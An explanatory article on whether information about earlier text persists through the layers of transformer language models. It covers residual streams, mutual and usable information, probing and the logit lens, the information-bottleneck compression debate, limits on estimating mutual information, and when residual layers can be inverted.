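# Does information about earlier context persist through the layers of a neural network?

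## What it means for information about earlier text to persist through layers

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. Each token becomes a list of numbers, which several dozen layers revise in turn, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. An instruction near the top of the text, such as to answer in French, has to affect these numbers somewhere if it is to affect the answer. It is less clear whether anyone could still find the instruction in the numbers at the fortieth layer. The layers might preserve it, or they might keep only a narrower result, such as "the next word is *Bonjour*", and discard the rest.

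Whether information persists matters to researchers trying to uncover a model's latent knowledge, which is what the model has represented or can retrieve but does not state. Elicitation means trying to bring out this knowledge by prompting, by training or by reading the model's internal numbers. Reading works only if the information is still present at the layer and place in the text where the researcher looks, in a form the tool can detect. Persistence also matters for privacy. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni et al., 2026) warns that users may be able to extract information that a model's owner assumed was inaccessible.

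### A grid of positions and layers

Most current chat models are decoder-only transformers, in which each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The model's hidden states form a grid, with one column for each token position and one row for each layer. Each hidden state is a vector of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Row 0 holds the embeddings, the starting vectors that the model looks up for each token. All the hidden states in one row form the layer matrix. In each row, the rightmost hidden state is the last-token state. The model uses the last-token state in the top row to compute the logits, which are the scores for the next token.

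Getting from one row to the next takes an addition. In the notation of Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, the update is

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

where F is whatever the layer computes. The old state stays in the sum and the layer's output goes on top. The running total up one column is the residual stream: the embedding plus everything the layers so far have written there.

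F has two parts, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write out separately. One, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each column by itself. The other is attention, and it alone crosses columns. For position t, an attention head compares the state at t with the states at positions 1 to t in the same row, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds to column t a weighted mix of vectors computed from those states. For a single cell, then, the update really reads

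h(l+1, t) = h(l, t) + F(h(l, 1), …, h(l, t))

An attention head in layer 20 reads the system prompt as represented in the output of layer 19. It cannot directly access the earlier representation in the output of layer 3.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so information persists by default. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared the stream to memory, where what one layer writes stays unless another layer actively deletes it. They also saw hints that some components do delete information, by reading it and writing out its negative. A plausible reason is that the stream has limited space. By the paper's count, at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one.

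### Counting in bits

Let Z be some fact about the earlier text and h a hidden state. The mutual information between them is the number of bits by which knowing h reduces uncertainty about Z:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z) is the uncertainty about Z before observing the state h, and H(Z | h) is the average uncertainty left afterwards. A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit. A state that reveals the outcome carries 1 bit about it, and one that always leaves an ideal observer (one with unlimited computing power) 90% sure of the outcome carries about 0.53 bits.

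The data processing inequality is the theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. If someone computes Y from X, with no other access to Z, then

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; X)

The reason is simple enough. Whatever Y reveals, a person holding X could also find out, by computing Y first.

Each row of the layer matrix is a function of the row below it and fixed weights, so a whole row can't carry more information about Z than the row below it, and information missing from an entire row can't be recovered in any row above.

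The data processing inequality does not apply to a single column, meaning the states at one position t across layers. The state h(l+1, t) depends on h(l, t) and on the states to its left, so information about the earlier text, Z, can reach h(l+1, t) without passing through h(l, t). The amount of information about Z at one position can therefore rise, fall and rise again from layer to layer. The only limit is how much the states at positions 1 to t in the layer below jointly hold about Z.

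### One bit, followed up the grid

Suppose that a developer's system prompt, the text placed before the user's message, contains either "Answer in French" or "Answer in German", and that a coin toss decides which. The two versions have the same length, everything after them is identical, and the text ends in a colon. The reply language is then exactly 1 bit. Here is one possible history of that bit in a toy model:

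| Row | What has just happened at the last position | Bits at the last position | Bits in the layer matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model looks up the embedding of the colon | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | An attention head fetches the language from the system prompt, adding a vector v for French or −v for German | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A later component writes the opposite vector and cancels it | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Another head fetches the language again | 1 | 1 |

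The colon's embedding is the same in both versions, so it doesn't carry the bit that distinguishes them. Attention brings the bit into the last column, which may then keep or lose it, depending largely on what comes next in the text. The top state has to carry the bit if the next word is *Bonjour* or *Guten*, because no attention follows the last layer, but predicting the digit 7 doesn't require it.

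Even if the bit is lost at the last position, the rest of the reply can still be in the right language. The next token has its own column, which starts at row 0 and can get the language from the system prompt again. Even if the bit were missing from all of row 30, the lower layers of the new column could still read it from the rows below row 30.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, saw something like this dip and recovery in a small masked language model, which fills in blanks using the text on both sides. They sorted hidden states from 5 million occurrences of common tokens into 10,000 clusters, and estimated how much the cluster at each layer revealed about the token at that position. The estimate fell through the lower layers and recovered in the top two. They pointed out that a whole layer cannot regain information it has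 lost, and inferred that the extra information at each position came from other tokens. That inference is reasonable but not certain, because clustering discards detail and part of the rise could come from states becoming easier to sort. In their ordinary left-to-right model, information about the current token only fell.

In real networks, unlike in the toy example, cancellation is almost never exact. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reasoned that there are only countably many sentences, while the space of vectors is uncountable, so two sentences should practically never produce the same hidden state. If they never do, the state determines the sentence, and strictly speaking no information has been lost. A later theorem establishes this property, called injectivity, for decoder-only models under stated conditions. The 2020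 argument ignores the finite precision of computer numbers, as Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged. Still, it makes mutual information an awkward measure here, because a faint trace in the tenth decimal place counts for as much as a clear signal. Estimates of mutual information are also fragile, which is one reason researchers dispute whether layers lose information about their input in a proposed "compression phase" late in training.

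### What a limited reader can get out

A more practical quantity gives up on the ideal observer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined the information that a stated class V of decoders can extract, which they called V-information:

I_V(h → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h)

The first term is the smallest average log loss that any decoder in V can reach without the state, and the second is the smallest that any decoder in V can reach with it. Log loss is −log₂ of the probability the decoder gives to the right answer. If V contains every possible decoder, the formula reduces to ordinary mutual information.

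Their leading example is encryption. With unlimited computing, an encrypted message determines its plain text, so the two carry equal mutual information about anything. But a class of ordinary language-processing programs can use almost none of that information until someone decrypts the message. Processing can therefore increase usable information. Xu and colleagues described this as a violation of the data processing inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) argues that it is not, since processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is mostly about wording, because the inequality concerns mutual information, which processing does not increase.

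In practice the decoder is usually a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict a property from hidden states. A linear probe computes

prediction = g(W·h + b)

with trained weights W and b, where g turns the raw score into a probability. How well it does depends on the probe as well as on the state. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to reconstruct the inputs of individual layers in image networks. Where a layer squeezed its input through a real bottleneck, wider decoders kept recovering more, so they treat their figures as lower bounds. "Recoverable" means little until one adds "by what".

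Many studies score probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

Suppose a probe for German gives two German conversations scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two French conversations scores of 0.7 and 0.2. The German conversation scores higher in three of the four possible German-French pairs, so the probe's AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe with a perfect 1.0 can still misclassify conversations in use if the threshold for flagging German is set badly.

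Information can be present in a hidden state without being readable, as adding a second bit to the example shows. The system prompt names French (A = 0) or German (A = 1) as before, and a later line tells the model to keep that language (B = 0) or switch to the other (B = 1). The reply should be in German when exactly one of the bits is 1, that is, when the exclusive-or of A and B is 1. Suppose a hidden state stores A in one coordinate and B in another.

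| A | B | Reply language | Score of a linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | French | b |
| 1 | 1 | French | w₁ + w₂ + b |
| 0 | 1 | German | w₂ + b |
| 1 | 0 | German | w₁ + b |

Anyone who sees both coordinates knows the reply language, so the state carries the full bit. Yet the two French scores and the two German scores have the same sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, whatever the weights. When all four combinations are equally common, the lowest log loss comes from answering "50%" every time. The information usable by a linear probe is exactly 0 bits, and its AUROC is 0.5 for every choice of weights. (Plain accuracy would mislead here. A hard cutoff can slice off one corner and get three of the four cases right.)

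An MLP can then write relu(A + B) − 2·relu(A + B − 1) into a third coordinate, where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. This expression equals 1 in the two German cases and 0 in the two French ones. The mutual information stays at 1 bit, but the linearly usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit.

The example also helps with a long-running argument about how powerful a probe should be. Pimentel and colleagues favoured the best-performing probe available, however complex, because a probe's score gives only a lower bound on the mutual information. Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes where possible, since an expressive one may compute the property itself. Both recommendations are reasonable, but for different questions. The strongest probe is best for testing whether information about the reply language is present at all, but it is unsuitable for testing whether the model has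 already computed the language, because it will combine A and B itself in a row where the model has only stored them.

The logit lens needs no training. It feeds an intermediate state straight into the model's own output layer, as if all the remaining layers added nothing:

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h)·W_U

LayerNorm is a standard rescaling step, and W_U is the matrix that turns a final state into next-token scores. Belrose and colleagues found the logit lens unreliable on several models of the time. In one example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. Their tuned lens first applies a correction, A·h + b, trained separately for each layer, and it gave sensible predictions at much earlier layers. Both lenses show which next token a state points towards, not everything the state contains. In the running example, a probe might read the reply language from row 1,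 while a lens shows no French words until the state begins to point towards one in the upper layers.

### Four questions, often treated as one

Papers on this subject often speak of information being "in" a layer. That can mean at least four things:

- **Presence.** Does the state, or the layer matrix, carry any information about the earlier text in principle?
- **Readability.** Can a particular decoder, trained on a particular amount of data, extract it?
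- **Location.** Can that decoder extract it at the last position, or only at the position of the original words?
- **Use.** Does the model's own computation draw on it?

Showing that information persists in one sense seldom settles whether it persists in another. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, observed that researchers commonly took a poor probe score to mean that the property was absent. But a linear probe can fail to recover the exclusive-or of two bits even when the layer encodes both, so a poor score does not establish that the information is missing.

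Experiments by Fedzechkina and colleagues clearly show that information about earlier input can be read from the states that produce a model's answer. They gave images to three models that handle both pictures and text, and asked for a one-word answer on whether a certain object was present. Linear probes on the states that produce that word recovered the object's colour and material with near-perfect accuracy, and also the properties of background objects that the question never mentioned. These results come from the best layer for each property, so they don't show that all of this information persists to the final layer. They also don't show that the model used the information about background objects to answer. That second limit may not matter to researchers looking for latent knowledge, who hope to find facts that play no part in the answer.

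A model's errors can show the difference between holding information and using it. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave models a list of pairs, each matching a name with a task, then some distracting text, then a question about one of the names. The fully trained Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, got 272 of 400 questions wrong. In 225 of those errors, a probe at the last position identified the right task, compared with the one in six expected from guessing among the six listed tasks.

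The output layer can preserve the right answer even when the model answers wrongly and a probe of its final state answers correctly. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example. Let the right answer Z be 0 or 1 with equal chance, let the final state equal Z, and let the logits for answers 0 and 1 be 0 and Z − 2. The second logit is always negative, so the model always answers 0. A probe of the state is right on every error, but Z can also be read from the second logit, which is −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1. The information is lost only when the model chooses the answer with the highest logit.

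They then ran the comparison on the real model, training one decoder on its final state and another on its logits. When the model's answer was wrong, the state decoder was right 14% of the time and the logit decoder 18%, so they detected no advantage for the state. The 14% is far below the earlier 225 out of 272 (about 83%). This second test read only the final layer, used question wording the decoders had not seen, and offered about 20 training examples per possible answer. Any of these could account for much of the drop, and reporting only that the answer "is decodable" would have left out all three.

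Finding out whether a model uses information requires changing its internal state and watching the output. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) explains that a good probe score shows that information is available, but not how much it shapes the representation. The probe may also be reading something else, such as a word's identity when the researcher meant its grammatical category. When Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed the state towards the answer that the probe had decoded, they corrected 174 of 271 errors, compared with 21 for a random push of the same size. This shows that the model can respond to that direction, though they caution that it may not rely on it without the intervention. Deleting information can also be inconclusive. Barez and colleagues point out that if the output stays the same, the model may have used a second copy elsewhere in the network.

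## Information-plane experiments and the problem of measuring mutual information

The idea that a network's later layers discard most of their input comes from a theory of deep learning that predates today's language models. It builds on the information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999 for compressing a signal while keeping the part that matters for some purpose. Let X be an input, such as a photograph, Y the label that a network should give it, such as "dog", and T a compressed description of X. The best description is the one that minimizes

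I(X;T) − β·I(T;Y)

The first term is the number of bits that T keeps about the photograph, and I(T;Y) is the number it keeps about the label. The constant β sets the trade-off between them, so a bit about the photograph is worth keeping only if it brings at least 1/β bits about the label. An optimal T leaves out the colour of the sofa behind the dog, because encoding it would use bits without adding information about the label.

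In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) proposed judging the layers of a neural network by this standard, with T as all the activations (neuron outputs) of one layer. They argued that hidden layers must compress the input for the network to generalize, or do well on inputs it has not seen. A description that keeps I(X;T) bits distinguishes roughly 2^I(X;T) kinds of input, so keeping more bits leaves fewer training examples of each kind. They expected existing training methods to move towards the optimum but not reach it.

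If the theory held for language models, latent knowledge would be hard to read from the upper layers, because a good layer should discard any fact that plays no part in the output.

### The 2017 experiment

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tested the proposal on a very small network. The network took 12 binary digits as input, giving 4,096 possible inputs, and produced a yes-or-no label. Its layers had 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. Each hidden neuron passed a weighted sum through tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. The researchers trained 50 copies from different random starting weights, using stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples.

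To get coordinates for the information plane, they sorted every activation into one of 30 equal bins between −1 and 1, then computed I(X;T) and I(T;Y) from the bin numbers over all 4,096 inputs. They repeated this during training.

The layers moved across the plane in two phases. For the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), their information about the label rose. From around epoch 350, their information about the input slowly fell for thousands of epochs. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this second phase the compression phase and presented it as their main result. They attributed it to the randomness of training. Once the errors are small, the random differences between batches outweigh the average correction, and the weights drift at random as far as a low error rate allows. In their view, this drift removes details of the input that the label doesn't depend on. They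 expected the same in larger networks but said this should be tested.

The compression phase is a claim about training time. It compares a layer at epoch 9,000 with the same layer at epoch 400. The paper also makes a claim about depth, comparing different layers at the same moment:

H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ … ≥ I(X;Ŷ)

where Ŷ is the network's output. This is the data processing inequality again. It holds for an untrained network as much as for a trained one, and it allows every "≥" to be an equality. Whether a system prompt survives to layer 40 is a question about depth, so a compression phase bears on it only indirectly. Every layer could lose the same bits during training, with nothing lost between layers. Or a network could lose a great deal from layer to layer from the start and never go through a compression phase at all. In the 2017 experiment, the first hidden layer had as many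 neurons as the input had digits, and it kept all the information about the input throughout.

### How an estimate can fall when no information is lost

For a network like this one, the true value of I(X;T) follows from theory. The network is deterministic: the same input always gives the same activations. So H(T | X) = 0, and

I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T | X) = H(T)

If the number of possible inputs is finite and no two give exactly the same activations, then T identifies X, and H(T) = H(X). With 4,096 equally likely inputs, H(T) is 12 bits in every layer and at every epoch. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that networks with strictly increasing activation functions, such as tanh, meet this condition for practically any choice of weights, even if deeper layers have fewer neurons.

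With continuous inputs, the mutual information is infinite. If an activation is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, knowing which half it lies in gives 1 bit about the input, knowing which quarter gives 2 bits, and knowing which interval of width 2⁻ᵏ gives k bits. The exact activation reveals the interval for every k, so it gives infinitely many bits. The same argument applies whenever at least one activation varies continuously with the input.

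So the true mutual information in the tanh network could not have fallen. The entropy of the bin numbers fell instead, and that entropy depends on the choice of bins. Suppose four equally likely inputs give a neuron the activations 0.10, 0.20, 0.80 and 0.90.

| Bin width | How the four inputs fall | Estimated I(X;T) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Each in a bin of its own | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
| 0.5 | Two in the lower bin, two in the upper | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |

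Binning can also make the estimate of mutual information fall during training when the true value has not changed. Suppose four equally likely inputs produce activations of 0.10, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90 at one point in training, and the researcher uses bins of width 0.25. Each input has its own bin, so the estimate is 2 bits. Training then moves the activations to 0.10, 0.20, 0.80 and 0.90. The same bins now give 1 bit, because the inputs share two bins. The true value is still 2 bits, since the activations still differ for all four inputs when read to two decimal places.

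Saxe, Bansal and colleagues showed this on the actual network in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), a critique first published in 2018. They reran the experiment with bins as fine as the computer's number format, and the measured mutual information stayed at 12 bits throughout training in most layers. It dipped only in the narrowest layers near the output, close to the end of training, when tanh was so near its limits that the computer rounded different activations to the same number. Compression also disappeared from most layers when they used bins that were narrower near −1 and 1, where the activations crowd together.

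Binning also makes comparisons between layers unreliable. Each layer computes its output from the exact activations below it, not from their bin numbers, so the data processing inequality doesn't apply to the binned estimates. In *Information Bottleneck*, Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) used 30 bins on a network with a different activation function, and the estimated information about the label increased from one layer to a later one, which is impossible for the true mutual information.

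### The dispute over activation functions

The public argument began when Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. They divided the range between the smallest and largest activations reached in training into 100 bins, and found no compression phase in any ReLU layer. Larger networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, showed the same contrast between tanh and ReLU with another estimator.

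A single neuron with a normally distributed input and a weight w is enough to explain the difference. If the neuron applies tanh and w is small, the outputs lie close to zero and fill few bins. As w grows, they spread over more bins and the estimate rises. When w is very large, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1, so almost all fall into the two end bins and the estimate drops towards 1 bit. Training usually starts from small weights and increases them, so the estimate for a tanh neuron rises and then falls. Half of a ReLU neuron's outputs are zero, but the other half have no upper limit, so they keep spreading as w grows and the estimate keeps rising.

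This is nearly the opposite of what happens to the actual information. ReLU can destroy information because it sends every negative number to zero, while tanh gives different numbers different outputs, except when rounding makes them equal.

In Lorenzen and colleagues' account of the exchange, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on the conference's public review site in 2017 that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information, and presented a ReLU network that did show two phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two further estimators and still saw no such phases. Morteza Noshad and colleagues later applied their own estimator to the disputed ReLU network and did see them. The disagreement seems hard to settle, since the estimators differed in what they added to the network and there was no informative true value to check them against.

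Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, gave a better reply to the critique, which had used one set of bins for the whole ReLU network throughout training. The largest activation can differ a hundredfold between layers and epochs, so an entire layer sometimes falls into the lowest bin, which hides any changes in its activations. Chelombiev and colleagues instead chose new bin edges for every layer and epoch, so that each bin held the same number of distinct activation values. In a second method, they added noise in proportion to the size of the activations.

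Some ReLU networks now compressed, but others that differed only in their random starting weights did not, and the average over 50 networks was nearly flat. Networks using three other functions that don't level off at both ends (ELU, Swish and centred softplus) did compress on average, as did ReLU networks trained with a penalty on large weights. The measured compression therefore does not require a function like tanh, which corrects an important point in the critique. But many of these networks learned the task without compressing, so the results still don't support the two-phase picture as a general account. The researcher also still imposes the adaptive bins, while the network itself computes with the exact activations.

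Saxe and colleagues also tested whether the randomness of training causes compression. They trained the tanh network on all the examples at once, so that random batches could not make the weights drift, and it compressed just as before. Networks that never compressed also switched from steady correction to random drift. The randomness of training therefore does not seem to cause compression.

### Noise that belongs to the network

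Adding random noise to the activations gives a finite value, but if only the analyst adds it, the result is as arbitrary as with bins. Saxe and colleagues illustrate this with a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Dividing the first weight by 10 and multiplying the second by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. But with a standard normal input, a first weight of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, this change reduces the measured information between the input and the middle activation from 3.3 bits to 0.5.

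Goldfeld and colleagues got round this by building the noise into the network, in training and in use:

T_l = f_l(T_{l−1}) + Z_l

where f_l is what layer l computes and Z_l is fresh Gaussian noise. The mutual information is now finite, it changes as the weights change, and it obeys the data processing inequality, since the noise in one layer reaches the next. Small amounts did little harm. An MNIST network made about 50 errors without noise and 51 with a standard deviation of 0.1, though at 0.5 it made 2,200.

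On the 12-digit task, a noisy tanh network did compress, and plots of its activations showed that this happened because inputs with the same label gathered into tight clusters. A one-neuron example shows exactly how clustering reduces the information. The neuron receives −3, −1, 1 or 3 and has to separate the 3 from the rest. Training first spreads the four outputs apart, and when there is little noise they can all be distinguished, so the output carries 2 bits of information about the input. Then the outputs for −3, −1 and 1 all approach tanh's lower limit and come so close together that the noise hides their differences, which leaves about 0.81 bits.

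A network with no activation function also compressed, so clustering did not require tanh. When the researchers added a penalty that kept the neurons away from their limits, the tanh network stopped clustering and compressing. When they doubled the noise level, the tanh network still formed clusters, but its mutual information hardly fell because the noise had blurred neighbouring inputs together from the beginning.

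Goldfeld and colleagues then found that the entropy of the bin numbers in the ordinary, noiseless network tracked the same clustering, and concluded that the earlier experiments had been measuring this clustering. That seems right. A falling curve on the information plane shows that activations have moved closer together relative to the size of the bins or the noise. It does not show that information about the input is gone, because a decoder that reads the activations more precisely may still recover it. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) likewise attributes the compression in tanh networks to added randomness rather than a real loss of information.

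### Networks that do discard detail

Computers round numbers, so a network with coarse enough precision does lose information. Lorenzen and colleagues used this rounding to avoid estimating mutual information. They trained networks in which each neuron could take at most 256 values (8 bits), so the bins were part of the network's own computation. For the task with 12 binary digits, they also ran all 4,096 possible inputs and calculated the mutual information exactly.

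The results partly supported both sides of the dispute. The output layer compressed in every case. Among the hidden layers, only the last compressed with tanh, and none did with ReLU. At 4-bit precision, the layers lost more information and the network fitted its task less well, while at 32-bit precision almost no information was lost between layers.

On MNIST, the same method detected small compression phases in a network that had a layer of only two neurons and classified about 90% of digits correctly. Networks with wider layers scored above 95%, and their measured information stayed at its maximum almost everywhere, even with 8-bit activations.

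Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, object that the MNIST figures are based on far too few images. A layer of eight 8-bit neurons has about 10¹⁹ possible states, and they estimate that a reliable measurement would need about 10³⁵ samples. The objection doesn't apply to the 12-digit result, which uses all 4,096 possible inputs rather than a sample.

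In their own experiments, they trained 375 networks whose hidden neurons in the fully connected layers could output only 0 or 1. They drew conclusions mainly from layers of ten neurons or fewer, where they judged the estimates reliable. Most networks ended training with at least 25% less information about the input than at their peak. In one network that classified 96.8% of MNIST digits correctly, the last hidden layer held only slightly more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so it had almost reduced the images to ten patterns, one per digit. The loss is real, because two handwritten sevens that produce the same ten binary digits are indistinguishable to every layer above.

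A language model's hidden state can hold far more than ten binary digits, because it has many coordinates and each can usually take tens of thousands of values. The binary networks show that a network can predict well after discarding nearly all the information about its input, but they give little reason to think that a language model does so.

### Whether good predictions require compression

The theory's prediction about unused facts depends on the claim that a network must compress to generalize, and the evidence for that claim is poor. Saxe and colleagues built linear networks that never compressed, and these generalized well or badly depending on the size of the training set. Their tanh networks compressed even while overfitting, which means improving on the training examples at the expense of new ones. Goldfed and colleagues' noisy tanh network scored 97% on new inputs when it compressed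 and 98% when the penalty prevented compression. Networks that are invertible by construction, discussed later with residual networks, can classify well without losing any information. Even in the 2017 experiment, networks trained on only 5% of the inputs lost information about the label during the compression phase.

Chelombiev and colleagues found that compression of the final layer went with better accuracy, but found no such link for the hidden layers. Nothnagel and Geiger found correlations in both directions. In one set of MNIST networks, those that kept less information about the input were more accurate (a rank correlation of −0.76 between information and accuracy), while in a set trained on pictures of clothing, those that kept less were less accurate (0.86). The amount of information a layer loses doesn't show whether it has dropped irrelevant detail or failed to learn.

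A network can also lose information about part of its input without a drop in the total. Saxe and colleagues gave a linear network 30 inputs that affected the answer and 70 that did not. Information about the 70 irrelevant inputs first rose and then fell, while information about the input as a whole showed no compression. The loss happened while the network was still learning the relevant inputs, not in a separate phase afterwards. Spiridonov and colleagues report a related finding by Marylou Gabrié and colleagues (2019), who saw compression even with ReLU when the task contained both relevant and irrelevant information. These results partly support the bottleneck idea, at least in these models. But for a system prompt, we need to know how much a layer retains about that prompt, which I(X;T) for the whole input doesn't measure.

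### Attempts at larger networks

Several groups have looked for a compression phase outside toy networks, with conflicting results. Ravid Schwartz-Ziv, the lead researcher on the 2017 experiment, later worked with Alexander Alemi on infinite collections of infinitely wide networks, which are easier to treat mathematically. Lorenzen and colleagues report that this 2020 work found no compression phase.

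Spiridonov and colleagues report that Kristoffer Wickstrøm and colleagues found fitting and compression phases in VGG16, an image network with 16 layers of weights. Their estimates obeyed the data processing inequality in all layers but one. The exception means that the method measured something slightly different from mutual information. It uses another definition of entropy, chosen because it is easier to compute for wide layers.

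Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, kept the standard definition of mutual information but reduced the dimension of the data. They trained a second network to summarize each image in a few numbers, injected noise as Goldfeld and colleagues had done, and estimated the information from the summaries. In an MNIST network they saw several fitting and compression phases rather than two, and these seemed to match periods when the error was falling faster or slower. The method is sound if the summary keeps the relevant information, but they also proved that it can fail completely. A linear summary with the lowest possible error by the usual measure can still discard all the information of interest, because a feature that varies little may carry all of it.

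Newer work has not settled on an interpretation. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review, describes the findings on compression as inconsistent. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) treats the two phases as established and compares them with grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. Researchers have since made estimates for large language models, which a later section covers.

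Spiridonov and colleagues measured reconstruction instead of mutual information. In nine image networks, they used a linear decoder to rebuild small patches of each layer's input from that layer's output, and scored the layer by the share of the patches' variance that the decoder reproduced. In seven of the networks, the score fell from nearly 100% in the first layer that combines neighbouring pixels to between 10% and 40% in the last such layer. The best predictor of a layer's score was whether it had enough output channels for the variation in its input, not its depth. Layers with enough channels scored close to 100% wherever they were in the network.

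They also compared trained layers with random ones of the same shape. Training made the input easier to reconstruct in some networks and harder in others, which doesn't fit a general rule that learning discards information about the input. The scores cover one step at a time and one kind of decoder, so a low score for the last layer doesn't show that information about the original image is gone. A score of 100% is easy to interpret, however, unlike a mutual information estimate.

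### How many samples a large estimate needs

A network's mutual information may be impossible to measure even if it is finite and well defined. The simplest estimator counts how often each pattern of activations occurs in N samples. The estimate can't exceed log₂ N, which it reaches when every pattern occurs once. Nothnagel and Geiger simulated this with coin tosses. For 20 fair coins the true entropy is 20 bits, but 1,000 samples can't give an estimate above about 10 bits, and the estimates began to fall below the true entropy at seven or eight coins.

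Goldfeld and colleagues ran into the same problem in practice with an MNIST network. Even when they sorted each activation into just two bins, the estimate for every layer stayed close to log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits throughout training, because almost all of the 10,000 test images produced a unique pattern. Measurements of distance and of single neurons showed that the activations clustered, but the estimates for whole layers did not reveal it. So crude bins make information appear lost in narrow layers when it is not, and in wide layers they miss the clustering they were supposed to detect.

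A cleverer estimator does not remove the problem. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered every method that promises a lower bound on mutual information, correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution of the data. They proved that with N samples (50 or more), the bound it reports will almost always be at most

2 ln N + 5

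in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For 10,000 samples that is about 34 bits.

The reason is the same as in the birthday problem. Suppose 10,000 samples are all different. They might come from a source with infinitely many possible values, but a source with only 15 billion equally likely values, which has an entropy of about 34 bits, would also produce 10,000 samples without a repeat more than 99% of the time. A method guaranteed to overstate the information only rarely has to allow for the smaller source. A related theorem in the same paper gives a limit of ln N, or about 13 bits for 10,000 samples, for a researcher who knows the joint distribution of the two variables exactly but can only sample each variable on its own.

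A prompt of 20 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 128,000 contains 20 × log₂ 128,000 ≈ 339 bits. A method of this general kind would need around 10⁵⁰ samples to certify that a hidden state carries all of them. With 10,000 samples, the estimate would be low even if a layer had kept the whole prompt, so a low estimate is not evidence that the layer has lost it.

The limit applies to methods that assume nothing about the data, and McAllester and Stratos note that stronger assumptions might avoid it. A researcher who generates the prompts has such an assumption for free, because H(X) is known to be 339 bits. All that remains is to show that H(X | h), the uncertainty left after seeing the hidden state h, is small, and a decoder can do that. Suppose that a decoder, fixed in advance, recovers 10,000 out of 10,000 new prompts exactly. With 99% confidence, its error rate e is then below 0.05%.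 Fano's inequality, a standard result that converts error rates into bits, gives

H(X | h) ≤ H₂(e) + e·log₂(number of possible prompts)

where H₂(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. The right-hand side comes to less than 0.2 bits, so the hidden state carries at least 339 bits about the prompt, to the nearest bit. A decoder's failure, like a poor probe score, would not show that the information is missing.

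## What residual connections preserve and what they do not

The binary networks lost information because each layer replaced its input with something coarser. A residual layer instead computes

y = x + F(x)

so the old state x stays in the sum. It is tempting to conclude that nothing can get lost. But the next layer receives only the total, and a total of 3 could be 1 + 2 or 2 + 1. Whether x can be recovered from y depends on F.

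### When a residual layer can be undone

The Lipschitz constant of F is the smallest number c for which

‖F(a) − F(b)‖ ≤ c·‖a − b‖

holds for every pair of inputs a and b. If c is below 1, each y comes from exactly one x, and there is a simple way to find it. Rearrange the layer's equation as x = y − F(x), put any guess into the right-hand side, take the result as the next guess, and repeat. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most c.

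If F(x) = 0.5x and y = 3, the procedure starts from a guess of 3 and gives 1.5, then 2.25, 1.875 and 2.0625. The error halves at each step, so the guesses converge to 2, which is correct because 2 + 0.5·2 = 3.

If F(x) = −x, whose Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, the output is 0 for every input, so this one layer erases everything despite its skip connection (the path that carries x past F). The procedure cannot recover the input, because x = 0 + x returns whatever guess it started from. A component that reads a feature from the residual stream and writes its negative erases a single direction in the same way, as in row 2 of the French and German example.

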